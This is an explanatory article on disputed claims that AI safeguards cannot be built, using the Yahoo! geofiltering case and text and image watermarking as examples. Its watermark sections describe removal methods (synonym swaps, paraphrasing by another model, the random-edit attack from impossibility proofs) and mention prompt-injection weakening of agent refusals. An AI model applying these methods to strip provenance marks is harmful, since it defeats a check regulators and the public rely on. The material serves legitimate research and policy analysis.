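# Contested claims that AI safeguards are technically infeasible

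## What it means to say that a safeguard cannot be built

An AI safeguard is a technical measure that prevents, reveals or undoes harm from an AI system. Some safeguards mark AI-generated text or images so software can recognise them. Others refuse dangerous requests, keep children away from adult material, or remove a person's data from a model already trained on it. When lawmakers propose requiring a safeguard, a common reply is that it is technically infeasible, which can mean that nobody can build it at all, that nobody can build it yet, or that it would cost too much to build.

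The claim that a safeguard cannot be built carries unusual weight. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue* that people treat feasibility as a condition for considering an option at all. A truly infeasible option drops out of the discussion, whereas an expensive one stays in, because the alternatives may turn out to be more expensive still. Policy that ignores real limits fails, but a mistaken belief in limits lets people in power "too easily off the hook".

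*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects many claims of this kind about the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Some critics argue that complying with the Act depends on solving open problems in explainability, human oversight and cybersecurity. Others argue that nobody could measure compliance, since experts have no agreed benchmarks for things like bias. Solving the open problems would not answer the objection about measurement.

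### The parts of a claim

To claim that a safeguard is infeasible is to claim that nobody can build it, or that it cannot meet a stated standard, at a stated cost and by a stated date. Philosophers use a similar template. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's version, in which a particular agent can or cannot bring about an outcome, by some action, in some context. A claim about an AI safeguard needs to specify five things: the safeguard, the standard it must meet, the opponent it must withstand, the cost and the date.

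A watermark is a pattern in generated content that people do not notice and software can detect. The claim that watermarking text is impossible might be true if the detector may miss only one essay in a million, but false if it may miss one in ten. It might also hold for a writer who rephrases every line but not for one who copies and pastes. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, describes the ability to watermark AI output reliably as heavily disputed, particularly for text. Unless the two sides mean the same thing by "reliably", they may not actually disagree.

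The date of a claim that a safeguard cannot be built matters because technology changes. Hamlin separates what physics permits from what people know how to do at a given time. Physics permitted space flight in the early twentieth century, but people did not know how to achieve it until later in the century.

Some claims about feasibility specify the effort and conditions they assume. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates methods by which countries could check on one another's AI projects. A rating of "Medium" means that a method needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. A sceptic can dispute these figures more easily than a bare claim that something is "infeasible". The ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11, and the authors say that they have low confidence in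 most of them. However, the "Low" rating covers both very hard engineering and political intractability, so the rating alone does not show which obstacle the authors had in mind.

### Six senses of "infeasible"

People use the word for at least six situations.

- *A proof rules the safeguard out.* Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2017 that a risk score cannot, in general, satisfy certain definitions of fairness all at once, a result that Guha and colleagues cite. The proof covers those definitions only. A law that asks for some other kind of fairness lies outside it.
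- *A determined opponent defeats it.* Chatbots refuse many dangerous requests, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can sometimes get the harmful answer by rephrasing the request or breaking it into smaller steps.
- *It is unworkable at scale.* A check makes two kinds of error: a false positive flags a case it should pass, and a false negative passes a case it should flag. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, warn that an operator who monitors many measures of a system at once risks more of both, enough to overwhelm the engineers.
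- *It is too costly.* A developer can rid a model of one person's data by training it again from the beginning without that data. The objection is the bill.
- *It conflicts with another aim.* Guha and colleagues note that calls for AI that better protects privacy can collide with calls for AI that discriminates less.
- *It is not ready yet.* Some methods correct a model after release without retraining it from end to end. In 2023 Shen and colleagues judged that they still needed work, above all for systems with many interacting parts.

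The same safeguard can be infeasible in several of these senses, and evidence against one may not apply to the others. For example, a working demonstration refutes the claim that a safeguard is "not ready yet", but does little to show that it would withstand deliberate attacks or work for a hundred million users.

Whether cost belongs on the list is disputed. Southwood thinks that whether something is infeasible and whether it is very costly are different questions. Hamlin is more willing to use the word "infeasible" broadly, at least for conflicts between values. On his view, if two aims cannot both be met, the combination is infeasible, much as making two products is when there is only enough steel for one. Both points seem right. Even when two aims cannot both be met, somebody still has to choose which one to put first. A developer who says "infeasible" and means "bad for privacy" has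 already made that choice, and a legislature might have chosen differently.

Outsiders often have trouble telling which sense applies because of information asymmetry, which means that the regulated company knows more than the regulator about what its technology can do and what a safeguard would cost. Even if the company is honest, the regulator has no way to know it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and wide variation in how much developers share.

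Some doubtful claims come from people other than developers, and some assert that a safeguard is feasible rather than infeasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals to regulate AI through its chips and computing power, finds that the main policy instruments assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. Vendors have a commercial reason to say that their products work. Well before modern AI, a single French court case involved an overconfident vendor, a reluctant company and a demanding order.

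### LICRA v. Yahoo!

In 2000 the American internet company Yahoo! ran an auction site that listed Nazi and Third Reich objects, as many as 1,500 that September according to *LICRA v. Yahoo! and Regulation of Online Content* (2003). Displaying such objects for sale is an offence in France. In April two French associations, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and the Union of Jewish Students, sued Yahoo! in Paris. On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered the company to take all necessary measures to "dissuade and make impossible" any access to the auctions from France.

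According to Tagliabue (2000), in *French Uphold Ruling Against Yahoo on Nazi Sites*, Yahoo!'s lawyers replied that it was technically impossible to identify users by national origin and block them. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out the company's position more fully, as several claims. Yahoo! argued that no technical means could satisfy the order. It also argued that if such means existed, they would cost too much, might endanger the company, and would to some degree compromise the internet as a space of liberty.

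The parties also disagreed about the standard. Yahoo! objected that no solution would let it comply "fully", and the judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), a related American appeal, emphasized that word. Counsel for the French associations told the same judges that "all necessary measures" was a mistranslation, and that the French meant something closer to all reasonable or available measures. That reading required Yahoo! to do what it could, whereas under the strict reading a single French visitor who got through would put it in breach.

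In August, Judge Gomez ordered a panel of three experts, letting each side name one and picking the third himself. The members were François Wallon from France, Ben Laurie from Britain and Vinton Cerf from the United States, an early architect of the internet. The court asked them to assume, as Yahoo! argued, that no technical solution could guarantee 100% filtering, and to give a figure for how effective each method would be.

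The panel estimated that Yahoo! could identify about 70% of French users by IP address alone. IP addresses are the numerical labels that computers use to reach one another online. Access providers assign them, and databases link blocks of addresses to providers and places. The French association of access providers told the panel that 20.57% of connections ran through providers whose addresses did not show up as French. A survey had found that 87% of people who connected from home used the association's members. Multiplying the remaining 79.43% of connections by 87% gives 69%, which is close to the panel's estimate.

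Most of the users missed were ordinary customers who were not trying to hide their location. AOL's French subscribers appeared to be in Virginia because AOL's network supplier had its headquarters there, and large companies' private networks caused similar confusion. Other users hid their location through "anonymizer" sites, which replaced their address with another. Several firms had told the panel that they could enable Yahoo! to meet its obligations. The experts found that one of them, Infosplit, could not locate AOL's French users, that a second firm's product had a similar gap, and that a third's, which relied on satellite positioning, was wholly unsuited to the case.

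To narrow the gap, Laurie and Wallon proposed that Yahoo! ask users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality on their honour. Yahoo! would store the answer in a cookie, a small file on the user's computer. They thought the two methods together would probably achieve a success rate "approaching 90%". That would require about two-thirds of the users whom the address check missed to tell the truth. In the passages of their report that the court reproduced, they cite no trial or survey of how many users would do so.

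Cerf did not join them. He wrote that users could lie and that many regarded both the question and the cookie as an invasion of privacy. He also wondered on what grounds a French court order should oblige users worldwide to answer. He concluded that relying on users' location for such filtering did not appear "very feasible". As the Ninth Circuit later remarked, he offered no alternative figure. At the hearing, he accepted the report's estimate for addresses.

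All three experts attached limits to their work. They confined their answers to the auction site because the complaint about other pages was too imprecise for them to propose anything. They saw no evidence that the 70% figure would hold in future, because providers were becoming more international and users more protective of their privacy. Yahoo! also could not screen out an object in advance if its seller had not described it as Nazi, though many sellers did use the word because it helped the sale.

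Gomez ruled on 20 November, giving Yahoo! three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs (about $13,000) for each day after that. The next day Laurie published *An Expert's Apology*. According to *LICRA v. Yahoo! and Regulation of Online Content*, he explained that the panel's answer on full compliance had been no, called the percentages "a rather flaky guess", and said that anyone could get round both methods trivially. Tagliabue had meanwhile reported the 90% as the finding of all three experts, though it was the judgement of only two, including Laurie.

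The case against Yahoo! was strong as an answer to "not ready yet", though, and it depended little on the panel, because the company was already showing French-language advertisements to visitors from France. Yahoo! called the technique crude. Gomez replied that, if so, the company was either wasting its money or misleading its advertisers, and he believed neither. The information asymmetry mattered less than usual because anyone in France with a web browser could see the advertisements.

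The evidence on scale and cost was thinner. Laurie and Wallon said that nobody could reasonably claim their scheme would slow the site down, since Yahoo! could limit the question to ambiguous addresses and to searches containing the word "Nazi". E-Commerce Times' *Yahoo! Can Censor Auctions, Experts Say* reports that Wallon told the court such keyword filtering was "very simple". This was expert opinion, unsupported by measurement. The passages in the order contain no cost estimate from the panel. Yahoo! said that it would need substantially more hardware, but the County Court of Paris held that it had failed to prove this with a convincing case study. The court added that a company which already refused to auction human organs, drugs and live animals could extend the ban to Nazi symbols at very little cost. A judge has to decide on the evidence that the parties bring, and the court did so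 fairly, but the cost of the filter remained unknown.

Full compliance remained impossible in practice because some addresses gave no clue to a user's country, but no one offered a proof that every possible method must fail. A French collector willing to lie or use an anonymizer could still reach the auctions, although Gomez added a check on the delivery address, which worked whatever the buyer had typed. Laurie thought the outcome "half-assed" but still a natural result of applying the law, which helps law-abiding people to obey and leaves others free to break it, just as they can slash tyres. The law professor Jack Goldsmith was more positive and said the ruling showed that geographical filters, "though not perfect, are feasible". The two men largely agreed about the technology but differed about how good a filter has to be to count as feasible.

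No percentage could determine whether the filter's benefits justified its harm to privacy and free expression. The experts declined to judge that, and wrote that their answers neither morally supported nor criticized the court's decisions. Gomez decided the question for France, under French law. In early 2001 Yahoo! banned auctions of items that promote or glorify hateful groups, for reasons that it said had nothing to do with the order, and by 2006 the French court had imposed no penalty. The ban applied to buyers wherever they lived, so it did not test the 90% estimate.

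## Marking generated text so that software can recognise it

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and a reader would rarely care which.

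To watermark text, the software chooses words using numbers calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens, instead of ordinary random numbers. These numbers look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recalculate them for a finished text and check whether the words follow them more closely than expected by chance. The pattern survives copying and pasting because it is in the choice of words, not in hidden characters.

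### A worked example

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the simplest version alongside newer ones. The simplest version sorts the vocabulary into two groups; suppose they are equal halves. At each step, the key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens are in the "green" half, and the software slightly raises the model's scores for those tokens before picking the next one. The halves change from step to step, so no word is always green. Someone writing without the key will choose green tokens about half the time.

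The detector counts the green tokens. If a text has n tokens and g of them are green, its score is

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Here n/2 is the count expected by chance, and √n/2 is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually varies by chance. For a text with 124 green tokens out of 200, the expected count is 100, the standard deviation is about 7.1, and z is about 3.4. Only about one unmarked text in 2,000 would score that high. A text of 50 tokens with the same share of green has 31 green tokens, and its z is about 1.7. About six in a hundred unmarked texts would score that high, so a teacher who acted on such scores would accuse about six of every hundred honest students.

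Factual text is hard to mark for a related reason. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the key cannot affect the choice. If only 50 of the 200 tokens leave a choice, and 62% of those are green along with half of the rest, the total is 106 green tokens and z is 0.85. This is lower than the z for the 50-token text on its own, because the forced tokens add noise and no signal.

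Replacing a word also weakens the watermark in the next few tokens, because each token's colour depends on the tokens before it. If colour depends on the previous four tokens and an editor replaces one token in ten at random, about 59% of the tokens keep their original colour, and z for the 200-token text falls from 3.4 to about 2.0. If the editor replaces one in four, only 24% keep it, and z falls to about 0.8.

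### Aaronson's proposal and SynthID-Text

Green lists change the model's probabilities. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed a scheme that does not change them. For each candidate token, the key yields a number R between 0 and 1. In the notation of *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), the software picks the token with the largest value of R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

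Suppose "overcast" has probability p = 0.7 and R = 0.5, while "grey" has p = 0.3 and R = 0.9. The values of R^(1/p) are about 0.37 and 0.70, so "grey" is chosen. Across all possible keys, it is chosen exactly 30% of the time, matching the probability the model gave it. To test a text, the detector recalculates R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). Tokens in unmarked text score 1 on average, while "grey" scores 2.3 here. Over a few hundred tokens, the excess above that average becomes hard to explain by chance.

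The drawback is that the key and the preceding words determine the next word, so a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer twice. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps more randomness. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, uses the key to score each one, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher-scoring token advances. More rounds make the mark stronger, but when the model is nearly certain of the next word, the candidates are all the same and the tournament has no effect. Nemecek and colleagues explain that one setting preserves the probabilities of any single response, while another alters them to make detection easier. Google has used the method in its Gemini products since 2024.

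### The tool OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had a working watermark well before the law required one. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had used Aaronson's work to build a detector for ChatGPT's text, had debated it for two years and had had it ready for about a year. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), releasing the tool was "just a matter of pressing a button", and it was 99.9% effective with enough text. That figure is hard to interpret without the length of the texts, the false positive rate and the amount of editing, since all of these strongly affect detection rates.

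The tool existed, so OpenAI could hardly claim that building one was impossible. It withheld the tool for a mix of other reasons.

One argument was that the watermark is easy to defeat. OpenAI said that it held up well against small changes, but that it was "trivial" for a user to get round it by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or inserting special characters between words and then deleting them. Later tests confirmed this technical claim, but it applies to people who try to evade detection, and many chatbot users just copy and paste.

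Another of OpenAI's technical premises was that the rate of false positives, though low, would still produce many across a large volume of texts. For example, a detector that wrongly flags one in every thousand texts that people wrote themselves will flag 1,000 in every million.

The fairness premise is harder to classify. OpenAI worried about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. A keyed detector is not especially likely to mistake their own prose for a machine's, because the words a person chooses have no connection with the key. But they may rely on the tool more, for honest purposes, and their text would then carry the watermark. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude is watermarked throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Researchers could measure how often this happens to different groups, but Nemecek and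 colleagues found that no company had published such results. Schools and employers would still have to decide whether a flag should count against the writer, however good the engineering.

The last premise was commercial. Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes survey figures from the *Journal*. In April 2023 a survey commissioned by OpenAI found that people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one. But 69% of the company's own users expected false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Willison concluded that watermarking put a company at a disadvantage and did not work, since a determined cheat could switch to an unmarked model.

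The survey question asked OpenAI's users to compare ChatGPT with an unmarked rival. A law that requires all the large providers to watermark their text removes most of the unmarked alternatives, but not all, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters) and run it without a watermark.

### Whether the watermark harms the text

The *Journal* reported that OpenAI's tool did not affect the quality of the text, and poor quality was not among OpenAI's reasons. The objection that watermarking lowers quality became prominent in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all their text, by default and worldwide, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Nemecek and colleagues write that thousands of people argued about it online and that the business press reported cancelled subscriptions. A program advertised as removing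 the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who called it unacceptable for a writing tool to "sacrifice an iota" of clarity or quality to embed hidden clues.

Google DeepMind had already run the largest test of this for the *Nature* paper. It gave some Gemini users responses from a watermarked model and the rest responses from the ordinary one, then compared how often each group clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that ordinary users do not notice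 the watermark. It would not satisfy Gruber, because people will seldom rate a response over a slightly worse word, and Google ran the experiment itself and published only the totals.

Nemecek and colleagues then tested Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. In prose, the watermark changed measured quality no more than changing the random starting number did. In code, it had no measurable effect on one model but lowered correctness by three percentage points on the other, which slightly supports the critics.

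Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* is less reassuring about AI agents, systems that act by calling other software. The company tested SynthID-Text on six models and found that it changed how often the models made such calls correctly. It also weakened their refusals when an attacker had planted instructions in the material they were reading. On some models the watermark altered behaviour more than a change in temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Lasso sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in finding such problems. But the result is plausible, because a single different token can break an agent's command.

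None of these independent tests used Claude. Anthropic says its internal testing showed no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it has not released matching outputs with and without the watermark, which outsiders would need to check this. The evidence so far goes against the claim that watermarking must degrade prose. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that two co-chairs of the EU's code of practice on marking also reject the claim, though one makes an exception for very short texts, for which the code of practice sets a threshold of 200 tokens. Whether watermarking must degrade software code or the output of agents is still an open question.

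### How much the detectors catch

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. The scheme sets an explicit limit on how much of the randomness in the model's word choice the key may use up. Its first author, Li Xiang, explained the idea in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper interview by 樊 (2026). Suppose a model would produce "warm" or "cold" with equal probability. Half of all possible keys might raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half might lower it to 30%. Across all keys, the two words remain equally likely. Under any one key, the choice is still partly random, so repeated answers can differ.

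OpenAI also published detection rates, which makes its launch more informative than Anthropic's. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the company set its detector to a 1% false positive rate and found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (some 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". In a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. OpenAI reported no meaningful loss of performance on standard benchmarks when it ran its Astra model with the watermark.

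Anyone willing to swap one word in four can usually avoid detection, and another language model can do the swapping in seconds. OpenAI was right about this in 2024. It launched a watermark in 2026 after the law changed, but its figures do not suggest that this one is much harder to remove than the one it shelved. The same figures also show that a detector of this kind catches most long passages that nobody has edited, which the 2024 argument left out. A regulator can use such a tool to estimate how much unedited chatbot text is in circulation, but cannot rely on it to catch a careful disinformation campaign.

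Sander and colleagues at Meta compared several schemes on a Chinese open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B. They used 200-token answers and a stricter false positive rate of one in a thousand, and adjusted each scheme so that the answers were equally varied. The second column shows results for speculative decoding, a common time-saving method in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

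| Scheme | Detected, ordinary generation | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (Google) | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain (OpenAI) | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal (Meta) | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 (Meta) | 91% | 89% |

The differences in the first column are small. The second column shows an engineering problem that the public argument mostly missed. When the large model rejects a drafted token, the replacement has to carry the watermark too, and in the older schemes it often doesn't carry it properly. OpenAI's own remedy for textGrain brought detection back up to 84% but yielded 5% fewer tokens per round of drafting. Meta's researchers were testing their own product, so the last row needs an outside check. If the result holds up, having to choose between the watermark and speed was a limitation of particular designs.

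Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They consider a very long text of n tokens in which editing has left the watermark on a fraction n^(−p) of positions, so a larger p means heavier editing. A second exponent, q, describes how predictable the text is. The chance that the next token is something other than the likeliest one shrinks as n^(−q). With Aaronson's scheme, some test can detect the watermark as long as 2p + q is below 1. With textGrain, in its basic form, p + q has to be below 1/2, which is the same as 2p + 2q below 1. The two conditions coincide when q is zero, so textGrain's disadvantage appears only in predictable text. The theorem describes a limit and does not give a detection rate for a text the length of a school essay. They also built a toy scheme that has the same kind of budget as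 textGrain and stays detectable where textGrain does not. The disadvantage therefore does not come from the budget itself, and a better design could recover some of the lost detectability.

Code remains the worst case. In the tests by Nemecek and colleagues, detection on code was near chance. Anthropic says much the same of its own watermark, which by design has little to work with where only one token is correct. (Whether any watermark could withstand a determined opponent is the subject of impossibility theorems, which the next section takes up.)

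### After 2 December 2026

The AI Act's marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives 2 December as the deadline for models that were already on the market. Anthropic's documentation suggests that the company complied. By 3 December, *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, going back to Opus 3, though six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control random choice. Google's coverage was narrower. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reviewed the public documentation in September and found that Google claimed a text watermark for the Gemini app and website, but not for the interface that outside developers use.

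The public still could not check whether a text came from these companies' tools. OpenAI opened its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, but in December the service was still in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and for some businesses with legal duties of their own. On the day of the deadline, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to offer the public such a check. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detector.

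Anyone in France could see Yahoo!'s French advertisements, but a watermark is invisible without the key, so outsiders have trouble establishing even that it is there, which matters for judging claims about feasibility. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for a watermark in Claude's output in September. He repeatedly asked the model to copy out a string of digits and then choose one of four words, to see whether the digits influenced the choice as a key would. A published test of this type found no watermark in ten configurations, on a model that Anthropic said was watermarked. The same test did detect the watermark in a small model that he had watermarked himself.

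He found one possible reason. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a sequence of tokens repeats, and if Claude's version also counts sequences in the user's prompt, copying the digits turns the watermark off in the text that the test measures. A redesigned test found a large shift in Claude Fable's choices and almost none in two sibling models without a watermark. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, which broke a rule he had set in advance, so he recorded the result as inconclusive. Anthropic later added watermarks to the siblings, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size with no refusals. This is fairly strong evidence of a real watermark, although an unmarked open-weight model showed an equally large shift for other reasons. Since a specialist needs thousands of queries to get this far, a regulator without access to the key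 will not get further by reading the company's documentation.

The same problem affects privacy. Anthropic states that nobody can trace its watermark to a person or organisation, and the published method embeds no identifying information. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by checking which key matches. Outsiders could not test which arrangement a company uses, so the users who suspected surveillance cannot prove it, and Anthropic would have to let an auditor in to disprove it.

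### Marking by region

In August, Anthropic said it was applying its watermark worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". Less than two months later, OpenAI announced a watermark that would be on by default only for eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI therefore appeared to have a way to limit a watermark by region, which Anthropic had said it lacked.

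Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, had already wondered about Anthropic's explanation. The software applies the watermark while it generates text, so a company needs no second model and could in principle turn the watermark on only for EU users. A reader answered that the AI Act can also cover a provider whose output ends up being used in the EU. On that reading, the user's location does not settle whether the Act applies, because a report generated in Chicago may go to a client in Munich.

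The two companies also cover different products. OpenAI's regional default applies to its own apps, where it deals with users directly. In its API, the interface through which other businesses build on its models, the watermark is off worldwide unless the customer turns it on. This leaves the hard decision of when to use it to the customer, who may know where the readers are. Anthropic also marks text from its API and from cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, where it often can't tell who the end user is.

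OpenAI's launch therefore refutes one version of Anthropic's claim, that a developer cannot limit a text watermark to European users of its own app. That version was never very plausible, since Yahoo! could locate most of its French visitors in 2000. The launch does not refute the version in which "durable" means a limit that holds across the API, resellers and text that crosses borders, because OpenAI has not attempted that. Anthropic did not specify which version it meant. It did write "yet" and said it would keep evaluating other approaches, so a regulator could ask about the claim again in a year. Anthropic may also have marked everything because that was easier and legally safer, in which case "we chose not to" would have been more accurate.

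## Marks that survive attempts to remove them

OpenAI described one design when it called its unreleased watermark "trivial" to get round. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, November 2023) made a much broader claim. It proved that, under two assumptions, no watermark in text, images or any other medium can withstand a determined attacker. A proof is the strongest kind of infeasibility claim because better engineering cannot overturn it, but this one holds only where its assumptions do and rules out only the kind of watermark it defines.

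This proof rules out strong watermarks, meaning ones that nobody with realistic computing power could remove without making the text or image significantly worse. It does not apply to weak watermarks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting, or edits to a limited share of the words.

### The theorem

An attacker does not need to preserve the original text. Boaz Barak, one of the six, explained this in a talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, using a student who has ChatGPT write an essay. The student just wants an A, so any unwatermarked essay that would earn the same grade will do. Many such essays must exist, because a detector that rarely flags honest writers' work has to treat nearly every good essay that somebody could write as unwatermarked.

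The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed answer is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

If both conditions hold, repeated changes remove the mark, much as repeated shuffling destroys the order of a pack of cards. After enough steps, the attacker's answer no longer depends on the one they started from. The secret key influenced only that starting answer, so the detector flags the final one no more often than it flags unwatermarked text.

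Q(x, y) is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of answer y to prompt x. The false positive rate, f, is the highest probability that the detector flags any fixed answer when the developer's key is drawn at random. A single random change preserves quality with probability at least p, and t is the number of quality-preserving changes after which the original answer has almost no influence on the result. In its exact form, the theorem is that an attacker without the key can, with probability of about (1 − f)/2, turn a marked answer y into an answer y′ that the detector does not flag and for which Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). The number of changes the attacker must try grows in proportion to t/p.

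With a false positive rate of 10%, the attacker succeeds 45% of the time. This is half of the remaining 90%, because the basic version of the result covers only marked answers of at least median quality. If the second assumption also holds for worse answers, the success rate approaches 90%. The attacker does not need to know which watermarking scheme the developer used, and can have much weaker models than the developer.

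The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one right answer, such as "Mathematica" after "Principia", because any change would make the answer wrong. But such an answer cannot carry a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the possible answers vary enough to hide a watermark, they also vary enough to allow its removal.

The theorem gives no value for t. For a real essay, it might be a few hundred changes or more than anyone could feasibly make, and how much the proof matters in practice depends heavily on that number.

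### The assumptions under test

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks, using 200-token news passages from an open-weight model. Average detection scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 to below 1.645, the level at which a detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. GPT-4 judged the original passages only slightly better than the altered ones. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, described the implementation as a proof of concept that "does not work perfectly or very efficiently". Its main weakness as evidence is that a language model, with no human readers, judged the quality of the altered text.

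Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested each assumption separately. For the first, they collected human verdicts on 795 edited texts and compared them with the verdicts of automatic judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o that they had trained for the task, scored 77% on F1, a measure that combines the two kinds of error. An attacker who relies on such a judge for hundreds of steps will accept many damaging changes and reject many harmless ones.

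To test the second assumption, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the result had come from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests, with stronger models handling the hard cases, so the edited texts still carried clear traces of the originals. The researchers also doubt that small edits can always turn one good text into another without producing bad ones along the way. For example, changing *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would probably produce some very muddled stories in between.

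This is good evidence against the second assumption, at least for the numbers of edits tested. It is weaker evidence on whether watermarks survive. A student's essay can lose its watermark but keep its argument and structure, and so remain traceable to the original. The attacker also needs to reach only one good essay that the detector doesn't flag, not every good essay.

Across three watermarks and seven kinds of editing, the attacks removed the mark 26% of the time on average. The rate fell to about 10% when human reviewers excluded texts that the editing had made worse. But an attacker would choose the most effective kind of editing, which succeeded against the three watermarks 18%, 23% and 49% of the time after human review. These figures are rough, because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and editing.

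The 2025 results show that the theorem's attack was unreliable with the models of the time. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that both assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so 77% may not be a ceiling. The attack was also designed to work against every possible watermark, which makes it inefficient against any particular one. OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, in which substituting enough synonyms hid most texts from the detector, are a better guide to what a motivated user can do to text today. A user who already has a comparable model without a watermark can generate the text with that model instead.

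### How much of a mark can be lost

Three of the six researchers later contributed to a different kind of proof, which makes no assumption about judging quality. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) treat the mark as a string of symbols and ask how many symbols an attacker can change before detection must fail.

A detector is sound if it almost never flags a string unrelated to the key, and robust if it still flags a marked string after tampering. Francati and colleagues proved that no detector can be both if an attacker can change more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols, where q is the number of different symbols available. For a mark made of bits, q is 2, so the limit is one half.

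In the proof, an attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss. Only about half of the bits change, because the rest happen to match the old ones, but the string is now completely random. A sound detector has to pass it and a robust detector has to flag it, so no detector can be both. Tolerating more false accusations does not help much, since a detector that may wrongly flag half of all random strings still misses about half of the marked strings scrambled this way. The limit is exact, because there is a simple code that works at any level of tampering below it.

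How much the limit matters in practice depends on what the symbols are. If they are text tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 99.999%, which rules out almost nothing, and real text watermarks fail well below it. The limit matters more for images, because some schemes hide a string of bits in the numbers from which the model builds the picture, and an edit that people can hardly see may flip many of those bits.

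Francati and colleagues tested one such scheme, which other researchers had published earlier in 2025. The mark survived noise, blur, colour changes and compression, even when these visibly spoiled the picture. None of these edits flipped more than about a third of the bits. Another routine edit left the picture looking the same but flipped close to half of them, and the software did not recover the mark in any of more than a thousand trials.

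That is a serious failure for the scheme, but it does not follow from the theorem. The theorem covers random, independent changes to the bits, and it does not imply that any particular edit must flip half of them. A scheme that stored its bits differently might survive the same edit. The proof does show that a better decoder cannot be relied on to recover a mark once the damage amounts to random scrambling, so a developer has to change how the mark is stored.

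### Image watermarks in use

Google's developers report more favourable results for their own product. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a watermark that the company adds to pictures after generation and runs "at internet scale". In the developers' tests, it beat earlier methods on image quality, detection and robustness to a wide range of changes. A developer's benchmark is reasonable evidence about ordinary handling, where the developer has good reason to want the product to work, but weaker evidence about attacks the developer did not think of.

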